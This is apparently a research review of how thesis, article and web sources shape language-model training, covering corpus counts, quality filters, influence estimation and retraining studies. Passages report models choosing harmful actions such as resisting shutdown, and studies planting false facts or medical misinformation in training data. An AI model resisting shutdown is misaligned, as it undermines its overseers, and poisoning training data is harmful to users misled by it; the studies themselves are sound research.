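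Institutional reports are easier to spot in this collection than in Olmo's, because Hugging Face lists the websites that contribute most. The top English sources include the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal government's publishing service and state legislatures, as well as arXiv and several scientific publishers. In other languages, European Union law, Japanese ministries, and Czech and Dutch university repositories rank highly. University repositories typically hold both student theses and staff papers, but the list does not separate them. One of the largest English sources is Equibase, a website with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records. These survived the removal of near-copies, probably because the names and descriptions differ from race to race.

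Developers have a practical reason to want this material. Hugging Face trained small models on different mixtures and found that those trained on PDFs plus a good collection of web pages did better on tests than those trained on the best existing web collection in the comparison. A developer who cares only about test scores would include the PDFs without judging whether a thesis or a ministry's report is reliable.

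### What quality filters reward

Developers often say that they train on "high-quality" text, which sounds as if it should favour better evidence. The filters themselves measure something else.

The Olmo team trained a small classifier to recognise good web pages from their wording. The good examples came from four collections: instructions with model answers, plain explanations by Reddit users, machine-written conversations, and real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The bad examples were a large sample of web pages. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer to a question.

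The score strongly affects how often a model sees a page. Within each of 24 topics, the team ranked the pages by score, dropped the lowest and repeated the highest. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. A clearly written page about a bogus cure could presumably outscore a dry but accurate summary of clinical trials.

Olmo's PDFs did not have to pass this test in the main stage of training. For the later stages, the team filtered them further by compressing each one with gzip, a standard file-compression program. Repetitive text shrinks a lot and random characters hardly shrink at all, so the team discarded the 20% of text that shrank most and the 20% that shrank least. The team also tried more elaborate filters based on how much each document relies on links between distant passages, but none worked better.

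Hugging Face offers two versions of its collection. For the main version, it used a model to remove spam from the English documents and kept most of the rest. The second, FinePDFs-Edu, contains the highest-scoring 10% of documents in each language. The score, which goes up to five, measures how useful a document is for teaching children from primary school to "grade school" level. Only material with nothing complex in it can score five. A large model scored about 300,000 samples, and a smaller model learned to reproduce its scores. In a trial, 93.5% of the documents scored below 1.5.

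Hugging Face also tried a scoring prompt that gave top marks to advanced research and expert analysis. Small models trained on the selected documents did barely better than models trained on unfiltered ones, and stricter cut-offs made the results worse. The company says this may be because none of its tests required graduate-level or expert knowledge. The school-level filter therefore did best on tests that could hardly measure a document's value to experts. A third prompt, designed to find question-and-answer material, ranked research papers below how-to guides, and the company used it only to catch spam.

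These filters also score only a small part of a long document. The model scores the first 2,048 tokens and, if the document has more than 10,000 characters, the last 2,048 as well, and the higher score is kept. In a thesis, the first passage is likely to be the title page, acknowledgements, contents and abstract, and the last is likely to be references or appendices. The methods and results lie in between. The Chinese master's dissertations in *Evaluation of the reporting quality of observational studies* had satisfactory abstracts but weaker methods, so a filter of this kind would base its score on some of their stronger sections.

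Neither Olmo's classifier nor the one behind FinePDFs-Edu takes into account who examined a document, whether a journal later accepted it or whether anyone has repeated the experiment. Both can still be effective at selecting text that improves a model's test scores. But a high quality score is not evidence that researchers in the field would give the document much weight. In FinePDFs-Edu, a good thesis may even score lower because it is advanced.

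### A Turkish model that read more theses than articles

Theses are easier to count in corpora for languages with less text online, where a national thesis archive can be one of the largest sources available. For example, to train TURNA, a Turkish model with 1.1 billion parameters, Uludoğan, Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and colleagues (2024) downloaded 486,166 graduate theses from Turkey's National Thesis Center and 407,146 articles from DergiPark, a platform for Turkish academic journals. After cleaning, 475,817 theses and 334,429 articles remained.

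The average lengths follow from the token counts:

- **Theses:** 15.24 billion tokens / 475,817 documents ≈ 32,000 tokens each
- **Articles:** 1.78 billion tokens / 334,429 documents ≈ 5,300 tokens each

There are 1.4 times as many theses as articles, and the average thesis is six times as long, so theses contain 8.6 times as many tokens. They make up 59% of the academic material by document count and 90% by token count.

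Uludoğan and colleagues changed these proportions for training by assigning each source a mixture weight, which is the share of training samples drawn from it. They trained on 42.7 billion tokens in total. Dividing the number of tokens each source contributed to training by the number available from it gives the average number of times the model trained on each token from that source.

| Source | Tokens available (billions) | Natural share | Mixture weight | Average readings |
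|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 25.33 | 59% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Graduate theses | 15.24 | 35% | 25% | 0.7 |
| Journal articles | 1.78 | 4% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Books | 0.61 | 1% | 10% | 7 |
| Parliamentary debates and student creative writing | 0.08 | 0.2% | 5% | 27 |

The chosen weights lowered the theses' share of the training data and raised the articles' share, so the ratio of thesis tokens to article tokens fell from 8.6 to 2.5. The ratio per document fell by about the same proportion. With natural shares, the average thesis would have supplied six times as many training tokens as the average article. With the chosen weights, it supplied 1.8 times as many (about 22,400 tokens, compared with about 12,800).

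Uludoğan and colleagues wanted to represent different kinds of language fairly, which is why essays from creative writing courses gained far more than the articles did. They did not aim to favour peer review, although the effect looks like that. The weights show how easily a developer can change the balance between theses and articles. Even a large change can leave theses ahead, since they still supplied a quarter of TURNA's training text.

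### Slovene, Serbian and Dutch examples

Slovene researchers have trained several models on much the same collection of theses, so we can see how the theses' share of a corpus changes as the rest of it grows. The collection, called KAS, comes from university repositories and covers bachelor's, master's and doctoral theses from 2000 to 2018.

Ulčar and Robnik-Šikonja (2022), in *Sequence to sequence pretraining for a less-resourced Slovenian language*, used the corpus for their SloT5 models, where it supplied 1.70 billion of 4.27 billion tokens. Vreš, Božič and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Model for Less-Resourced Language with 1 billion parameters*, used it for GaMS 1B, along with more web pages and text in English and languages close to Slovene. Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, describe a larger successor,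 GaMS3-12B.

| Model and stage | Thesis tokens (billions) | All tokens (billions) | Thesis share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SloT5 | 1.70 | 4.27 | 40% |
| GaMS 1B | 1.66 | 28.13 | 6% |
| GaMS3-12B, main stage | 2.73 | 100.88 | 2.7% |
| GaMS3-12B, long-document stage | 2.26 | 20.11 | 11.2% |

Theses fell from two fifths of the training text to less than a thirtieth as the developers found more text of other kinds. In the newest model, their share rises again in the long-document stage, much as the share of PDFs does in Olmo 3. Vreš and colleagues limited this stage to the sources they considered best, and converted theses from 2019 to 2024 especially for it. Both GaMS models started from existing models that had already trained on far more text, mostly in English, so their percentages describe only the additional training. SloT5 was trained from scratch, so its 40% covers all of its training text.

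Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The Slovene theses come to 1.66 billion tokens with a tokenizer made for Slovene and 3.61 billion with one made for English, which breaks unfamiliar words into more pieces. They would make up 7.6% of the GaMS 1B corpus by the second count. It is therefore safer to compare counts within one corpus than between models.

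Students below doctoral level wrote most of this Slovene text. *KAS-term* (2019), a study of technical vocabulary, reports that the collection then held 700 doctoral theses with 40 million tokens. That is a little over 2% of the 1.7 billion tokens that SloT5's developers counted. The two figures may come from different releases, but no plausible correction would make doctoral theses a large part of the collection. The best evidence for the reliability of theses concerns doctoral work, so it covers very little of the text these models were trained on.

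In Serbia, Škorić and Janković (2024) built a corpus entirely from doctoral work, using 11,624 dissertations from a national repository (*New Textual Corpora for Serbian Language Modeling*). An earlier Serbian model had trained on dissertations from the same source. Škorić and Janković value these texts because someone has read and corrected them before publication. Such checking is closer to a measure of scholarly standing than resemblance to chatbot answers is, though it does not ensure that a dissertation's findings are correct.

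*The advantages of context-specific language models* (Gonçalves, Jelicic and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model that Erasmus University Rotterdam trained entirely on its own documents. The training data contained 16,983 student theses (864 million tokens) and 75,355 research documents (1.92 billion tokens), so theses made up 18% of the documents but 31% of the tokens.

### Licences and pirate libraries

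Olmo's crawler respected paywalls, but a commercial developer may have paid for access or used pirated copies. If so, its training data would include the full text of both the thesis and the article in the example above.

Good evidence shows that AI developers have pirated books. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and trained models on some of them. Alsup held that training on books was lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The record in another case decided that month showed that Meta had downloaded books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, to train its Llama models.

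Neither case was about journal articles, but Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in March 2025 that Library Genesis held 81 million research papers. Publishers also sell access legally. Wiley, one of the largest academic publishers, reported $40 million in revenue from AI licences and related business for the financial year that ended in April 2025. Readers cannot tell from these totals which articles a developer received or how heavily it weighted them.

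Access on this scale could reverse the balance between theses and articles. At the Turkish average of 5,300 tokens per paper, 81 million papers would contain about 430 billion tokens, more than half as much as all the PDF text in Olmo 3's main mix. Matching that would take more than 13 million theses of the Turkish average length. If a company trained on anything like the whole library, its model was probably trained on far more text from articles than from theses. The objection is therefore strong for the leading commercial models, but outsiders cannot settle it without knowing what data those companies used.

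Legal access can also change the mix. For GaMS3-12B, Vreš and colleagues obtained out-of-copyright newspapers, journals and books from Slovenia's national library, which supplied 12.7% of the main stage, nearly five times as much as the theses. Common Corpus, an open collection of about two trillion tokens, accepts only text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence. This rule excludes paywalled articles without such a licence but allows theses that their authors or universities have released on suitable terms.

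The Erasmus model is one example of what happens when a developer has the articles. Gonçalves and colleagues collected the university's research from its own records, and copyright prevents them from sharing the corpus. Research documents by the university's staff outnumbered theses by more than four to one and supplied most of the text. But the average thesis contributed about 51,000 tokens and the average research document about 25,000, so the average thesis had about twice the weight in training.

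## How can the influence of one kind of source on a model be measured?

Token counts show how much of a model's training is on theses, but not what the model learns from them. A model trained on a billion tokens of theses could produce the same claims as one trained without them if journalists and bloggers had already covered the same findings. To measure influence, researchers have to work out how the model's output would change if its training text were different. The best methods require retraining a model, while those that use the least compute give little evidence about this.

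### Searching the training text

When a developer publishes its corpus, anyone can look up what is in it. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built tools to count and search the contents of ten large corpora. They found that arXiv supplied more than 12% of one corpus, RedPajama, and that about half of RedPajama's documents were duplicates.

Infini-gram, a newer search engine, can find an exact phrase among trillions of tokens. It treats every position in the corpus as the start of a string and sorts these strings alphabetically. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the sorted list, so the program can find and count them in a few dozen steps, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

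*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to trace a model's answers. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps those made of the rarest words, and shows up to ten documents containing each one. The researchers tested it on 98 conversations with OLMo models. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters, and its training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Tracing an answer took 4.5 seconds on average. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the first document shown at 1.82 out of 3.

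Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document had any effect on the model's answer. If a model says that warning labels reduce sharing and OLMoTrace finds the same sentence in a master's thesis, the model might have learned the claim from a thousand other pages that word it differently. The program also merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not occur as a whole anywhere in the corpus, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out.

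Exact search also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on computer code by renaming the variables. OLMoTrace still did well on very short passages but no longer ranked the true source first on longer ones. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers to moral questions, 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's preliminary reasoning and only about 1% in its verdict. This is partly because verdicts are short, but the matches still reveal little about why the model reached its verdict.

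Searching training data is more informative when it compares stages of training. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted phrases in the training data of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. Sentences in which an AI denies being conscious were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used for post-training. A similar count might show whether a model learned to say "the evidence is mixed" from researchers' writing or from its developer's examples, though the evidence would still be correlational. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) finds that the political leaning of open corpora correlates with the stances of models trained on them, and notes that this does not establish causality.

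### Estimating influence from gradients

Influence functions estimate what would happen if a document were missing, without training a second model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- z is a training document, and q is a question together with the answer that the researcher wants to explain.
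- L is the loss on a text, the average of −log P that training tries to reduce.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, a list with one number for each parameter. Each number shows how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases from its value at the end of training.
- H is the Hessian, a square table that describes how the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less weight to changes that would make the model much worse on the rest of its training data.
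- ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up, after H⁻¹ has been applied.

A positive score I means that the document supports the answer. If the model was trained on n documents, removing this one should raise the loss on the answer by about I/n.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with ∇L(q) = (2, 1) and ∇L(z) = (1, −1), and that H were diagonal, with entries 4 and 1. The score would be (2 × 1)/4 + (1 × −1)/1 = −0.5, so the document makes the answer less likely. Without H, the score would be 2 − 1 = 1, which suggests the opposite.

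For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compress each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, estimate H from how the gradients vary together, and scale all gradients to the same length so that a few large ones do not dominate. The compressed gradients for their corpus still take up 87 terabytes. Another method, K-FAC, approximates H one layer of the model at a time. The simplest methods leave H out.

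The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. A more serious problem for studying theses is that the formula estimates the effect of removing one document at a time. If 500 theses make the same claim, removing any one of them may change nothing, even if removing all 500 would change the model's answer.

Chang and colleagues tested their method, TrackStar, on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a 160-billion-token corpus. For 5,415 facts, they compared the passages that TrackStar scored as most influential with those chosen by BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method. They then gave the model one extra training step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

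| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

The passages that state a fact are therefore often not the ones that affect the model most. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while the sentences TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90. Some of TrackStar's selections make sense. For a question about a person's native language, the top passage gave the person's birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Others look like noise, such as a blurb for a gaming podcast selected for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

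Sindlinger and colleagues found the same pattern with K-FAC. They trained small models on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with and without the sentences relevant to a fact, and studied facts that only the models trained with those sentences had learned. Of the ten sentences scored most influential for each fact, 19% mentioned both halves of it, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Chang and colleagues report that the text that states a fact and the text that most influences the model overlap more as models grow, though the two still differed in their largest model.

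Part of the gap may be measurement error. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK, a widely used method, found about 90% of these documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. The share found by a method related to K-FAC fell less, from 70% to 45%.

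Yu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document express the fact, and a score for the whole document averages them with all the others. The usual loss also multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a fact the model already predicts with high probability adds little to the score. Correcting for this and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The averaging problem is presumably worse for a 32,000-token thesis that states its main result in a few sentences.

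Attribution scores contain some causal information. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) found that removing the sentences scored as most influential and retraining the model damaged its grammar more than removing the same number at random. That check took about 5,700 GPU-hours. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make, so a study of theses should report results from several methods.

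### Retraining without a source

The direct test is to train two models in the same way, leaving the source out of one of them. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, did this with news. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and for one model they removed 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the text. That model averaged 42.6 on ten general tests, compared with 42.8 for the model that kept the publishers. It did no worse on questions about political claims.

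Fan and colleagues think other websites had republished the news or reported the same facts. Theses could be equally replaceable, because deleting one from a corpus leaves the article based on it and the papers that cite it. But these tests use questions with correct answers, and a model's average score on them could stay the same while its position on disputed questions changed.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to a position, namely what a model says an AI assistant would do. They trained two models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text without documents about AI, which had made up about 9% of it. They repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the totals equal. They then described situations to both models and asked whether the assistant would take an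 acceptable action or a harmful one, such as resisting being shut down. The model trained on all the text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, and the filtered model chose it 31% of the time.

This is good evidence that removing one kind of text can change which answer a model prefers, although the filter removed text by subject rather than by type of document. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, so their error bars reflect different wordings of the questions, not variation between training runs.

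A retraining study also needs to show that an effect comes from the particular text removed and not just from the smaller corpus. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that removing the sentences about certain facts lowered accuracy on those facts, while removing a similar amount of other text as a control hardly changed it.

The main drawback is the computing time, which for Tice and colleagues was about 20,000 hours on H100 chips for each model. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, reduce it by starting from a partly trained model, editing the documents that come next and repeating only that part of the training. Their results also show that the usual ways of finding relevant documents do not fully explain a model's knowledge. Fan and colleagues used a similar shortcut and found that leaving out major biomedical publishers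 reduced performance in biomedicine. Such shortcuts may exaggerate a source's influence if they add it near the end of training, because models tend to retain more of the material used then.

### Planting invented facts

A real claim usually has many sources, which are hard to remove completely, so researchers can instead invent a claim and control how many documents support it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on documents supporting 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and only 32% with 500.

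Slocum and colleagues used larger doses, from 500 to 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. By 10,000 documents, models had largely accepted the more plausible falsehoods, but more documents further increased their acceptance of absurd ones. Ten thousand documents contain 5 million tokens, about as many as 156 Turkish theses of average length. The doses are not equivalent, though, because every planted document is about the false fact, while most of a thesis is about other things.

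Both experiments further trained models that were already complete. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, instead planted invented facts during pretraining, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured how much probability the model assigned to these facts and adjusted how often they would appear from then on. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. This was one of ten experiments in the same training run, which together altered 1.8% of the text. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the experiments hardly interfered with one another, so researchers who cannot afford their own run might share one.

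Researchers need to test a model even on invented facts before training it on them. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that larger models scored above chance on multiple-choice questions about fictional events before training on any text about them, presumably because some answers are easy to guess. Invented facts also make a model's answers look easier to change than they may be on a real dispute, where its training data already includes arguments on both sides. They are better suited to comparisons that keep the claim the same and vary only its style or the number of repetitions.

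### When the training data is secret

None of these methods works properly on a model whose developer keeps its data and parameters private. Outsiders sometimes use membership tests to estimate whether a document was in the training data, usually by checking whether its wording is unusually predictable to the model. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 of these tests on OLMo 2, whose data is public. They compared documents from the training data with documents outside it, matched for vocabulary and, where possible, quality and date.

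The best tests for whether a document was in a model's training data scored 0.68 on average. This means that, given one document from the training data and one from outside it, they picked the right one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the two best, which compares how predictable a text is to the model with how far a compression program can shrink it, averaged only 0.59 on pretraining text. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the documents from inside and outside the training data, scores changed by up to 0.42. A test that appears to detect theses in the training data might therefore be detecting their age or vocabulary. Even a perfect test would show only that a thesis was in the data, not that it influenced the model.

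*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains why experiments on closed models are also hard to interpret. Developers change these models, sometimes without announcing it. For example, accuracy at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released three months apart. Hidden instructions, filters and web searches can also affect an answer, and users often cannot see the probabilities behind it.

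Researchers can study public corpora as stand-ins for a model's training data, but the results are hard to interpret. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counts how often news outlets appear in such corpora alongside the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' preferences among the outlets. This could mean that such mentions have little effect, or that the models trained on something else. Researchers can also post an invented claim online and see whether chatbots repeat it, as they have with preprints about a made-up disease. However, a chatbot with web access may have looked the claim up.

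### An experiment for theses

Nobody appears to have run a retraining experiment on theses, but existing work suggests a feasible design. Researchers would train pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models, each model on 100 billion tokens. The two models in a pair would share 98 billion of those tokens. The other 2 billion would come from theses for one model and from journal articles on the same subjects for the other. At the average lengths of Turkish theses and articles, that is about 62,500 theses or 377,000 articles.

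A 2% share is about ten times the rough estimate for Olmo 3, which makes an effect easier to detect. If one appears, the researchers should repeat the experiment at 0.2%. They would also need to remove other copies of the theses and articles from the shared text.

The two models in a pair would start from the same random parameters and train on the shared text in the same order. Repeating this with five random seeds, each setting different starting parameters and a different text order, would show how much results vary by chance. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found training largely stable, with some exceptions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a check in which the standard deviation of average test scores across three seeds ranged from 0.03 to 0.56 points. Scores on single disputed claims probably vary more than averages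 over whole tests.

Before training, the researchers would choose 200 contested claims on which the theses and articles tend to disagree, and record which side the theses favour. For instance, theses might be more likely to report that warning labels make no difference. The researchers would then score how strongly each model's answers favour the theses' side, from 0 to 1, averaged over ten wordings. They would separately record the probability that the model answers that the evidence is mixed. The results might look like this.

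| Seed (all figures invented) | Thesis model | Article model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The average difference is 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.06. Under a sensible rule, fixed in advance, this would count as an effect if the interval excludes zero and the average is at least 0.03, which excludes tiny but consistent differences. The difference should also be clearly larger than the one produced by swapping in a different set of articles, which requires a third model for each seed. If compute rises in proportion to parameters and tokens, the figure from Tice and colleagues implies about 800 H100 hours per model. All 15 models together would then take less compute than one of theirs.

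If no difference appears, the models may have been too small to learn from such documents. To check this, the researchers could insert a few invented findings into both the theses and the articles. If the models fail to learn those, the experiment provides little evidence about the real claims.

If a difference appears, the most likely explanation is that the theses differ in content from the articles. Doctoral theses tend to report smaller effects than journal articles, and a model could reflect this without treating a thesis as a special kind of document. To test for an effect of the document type itself, researchers could use theses and articles that come from the same projects and reach the same conclusions.

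Length is harder to control for. The same 2 billion tokens hold six times as many articles as theses, and so six times as many abstracts. Cutting every document to its abstract and a fixed-length results passage would help, although a shortened thesis is no longer much like the documents models normally train on. Dates are easier, since the researchers can match the two sets by year. To test the effect of style, they could have a language model rewrite both sets in the same plain prose, then repeat the training. If the difference disappeared, style would be the likely cause, provided the rewriting had not changed the claims.

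## When training documents disagree, which version does a model learn?

Nobody has yet run this experiment with theses, but researchers have trained models on other kinds of conflicting text, including invented biographies, wrong arithmetic and false news. The models usually learned the version that appeared more often. Style, variety of wording and agreement with the rest of the corpus also made a difference. Notices saying that a claim was false had surprisingly little effect.

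### How often a claim appears

When two versions of a fact are equally common, a model tends to learn both. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes training four small models on contradictory statements. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, gave each version an average probability of 0.37, and the other three were almost as evenly split. When trained on only one version, the models gave it a probability of 0.60 to 0.66. When the researchers reworded the questions, GPT-2 XL produced both answers in 48% of cases and the other models in more than 65%. If a dispute has equal numbers of documents on each side, the answer a user gets may therefore depend on how the question is worded.

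A modest majority of training documents can lead a model to prefer a wrong answer. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems with a mix of correct solutions and solutions that followed one consistent wrong rule. When 60% of the solutions were wrong, the models preferred the wrong version in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they preferred it in 90%. In both cases, they preferred the majority version more often than its share of the training text. If models treat research claims the same way, a model trained on documents split 60:40 would usually state the majority's claim rather than report the split.

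Frequency also affects whether a model learns a claim at all. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares the accuracy of nanochat, a small open model, with the number of training documents that contain each answer. Nanochat was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. The relationship is loose, though. A billion-parameter model tracked in *LMEnt* (2025) learned some facts with ten mentions or fewer and forgot others with more than 1,000. Larger models recall more facts on average, but the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that failures on rare and specialised facts persist.

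A thesis's own result is probably a rare fact in the training data, since it may appear only in the thesis and one article based on it. The famous experiments in its literature review appear in many other documents.

### When a small source teaches almost nothing

A model may learn almost nothing from a source that makes up too little of its training text, even over a very long training run. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer.

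A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the training text or less, and improved steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing at 30% but reached about 80% accuracy at 40%. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the smaller model trained on each one about 3,000 times and still scored near zero.

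Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. Training favours whatever most reduces the average prediction error. A common pattern of English helps a model predict millions of sentences, but an invented person's birthday helps with only a handful, so a small model uses its capacity for the patterns. The critical share falls as models grow, so the 30% figure does not apply to a large commercial model. However, the researchers saw the same kind of jump in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

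They also found that models could learn more people in total from a smaller set of biographies. Dropping some at random meant that each of the others appeared more often. So what a model learns depends on how often each fact appears as well as how much of the corpus the source makes up. American theses are about 0.2% of Olmo 3's training mix, by the rough estimate given earlier. Many of them report a result that hardly anyone else reports, so a model could learn the claims that theses share but few of their individual findings.

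For the same reason, a tiny amount of text might have an effect if it repeats the same claim. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a training set. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests did not change. This need not contradict the threshold result, because Gu and colleagues trained a small model to memorise 1.6 million separate facts, and the false medical text may have concentrated on far fewer claims.

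### How many wordings it appears in

Restating a claim in different ways teaches it to a model more thoroughly than repeating it in much the same words. Slocum and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 documents supporting each false fact and varied how diverse those documents were. Diversity made little difference when the researchers asked the model about the fact directly, but a large difference on tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it.

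They also cut the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 without changing the length of training, so the model trained on each one many times. Belief in one absurd claim fell from 80% to 50%, but belief in the more plausible claims stayed about the same.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports a similar benefit for true facts. The researchers had language models rewrite documents in other forms, such as textbook passages, and trained OLMo 2 7B on the results. A mixture of forms did best on three of the four measures. When they compared different models as rewriters, OLMo learned more from those that produced more text (correlation 0.68), but not from those that had learned more of the facts (−0.18). Each comparison covered only ten or eleven rewriters, so these correlations are uncertain.

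If two hundred students describe the same experiment in their literature reviews, each will word it differently and discuss it alongside different studies. This repetition and variety ought to make the experiment's conclusion easier for a model to learn, though that is an inference from documents that machines wrote for training.

### Formal style

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether style affects which version a model learns in 2024, on models that are now old and small. They invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting biographies, each in a different style. For example, Olivia Hamilton might be born in Nanjing in 2012 in newspaper-style texts and in Paris in 1803 in novel-style texts. They wrote 50 templates for each style with GPT-4's help, and put each version of a person's biography into five of them. Because the people were invented, nothing in the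 models' earlier training could favour either version.

The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B on this material and compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of the two versions. The table shows how often it gave the higher probability to the version that appeared in the first-named style during training.

| Comparison | Birth dates | Average of the other four facts | All five facts |
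|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.9% |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6% | 56.5% | 60.7% |
| Scientific report over social media | 76.0% | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 74.5% | 55.7% | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 48.3% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 52.9% | 49.5% | 50.2% |

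The model preferred formal text to informal text but showed no preference between the two formal styles or between the two informal ones. Birth dates account for much of the preference for formal text. On the other four facts, the model favored scientific reports over social media only 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

When the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still preferred the scientific version to the novel version 64.2% of the time, so the preference did not come from the wording of the test. The model also learned formal text faster when the documents did not conflict. Among other models, Pythia-6.9B preferred newspapers to social media in 77.3% of tests, and two Chinese models did so in 57.2% and 60.1%. The preference grew with model size within the Pythia family, so there is no particular reason to expect it to vanish in larger models,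 but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a current one.

The closest newer evidence comes from experiments on Llama 3.3, in which Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false training documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or absent. These changes made no difference to the model's belief in the false claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower that belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. The work is not a replication, because the documents did not compete with a rival version in another style.

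Theses are formal, technical and mostly well spelt, all features that helped in these experiments. If the results carry over, a thesis would have some advantage over a forum post that contradicts it and none over a journal article, and the university's name on the title page would add little. But none of the experiments used theses, and a one-paragraph biography in the style of a scientific report is a poor substitute for one.

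### Why would a model prefer formal text?

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn more from news-like text than from novels because facts in news reports tend to match facts elsewhere in a corpus, while facts in novels often do not. Learning more from news-like text therefore makes a model better at predicting the rest of the corpus. They call this the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis.

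To test it, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, and opened biographies with "According to" and a newspaper's name.

1. For some people, the model trained on one biography from each group, with conflicting facts, plus ten biographies that named no source. These extra biographies supported group A's version in a fixed proportion, from five out of ten to nine out of ten.
2. For other people, the model trained on one biography from each group and nothing else.
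3. The researchers then checked which version the model preferred for the second set of people, where only the newspaper's name could help.

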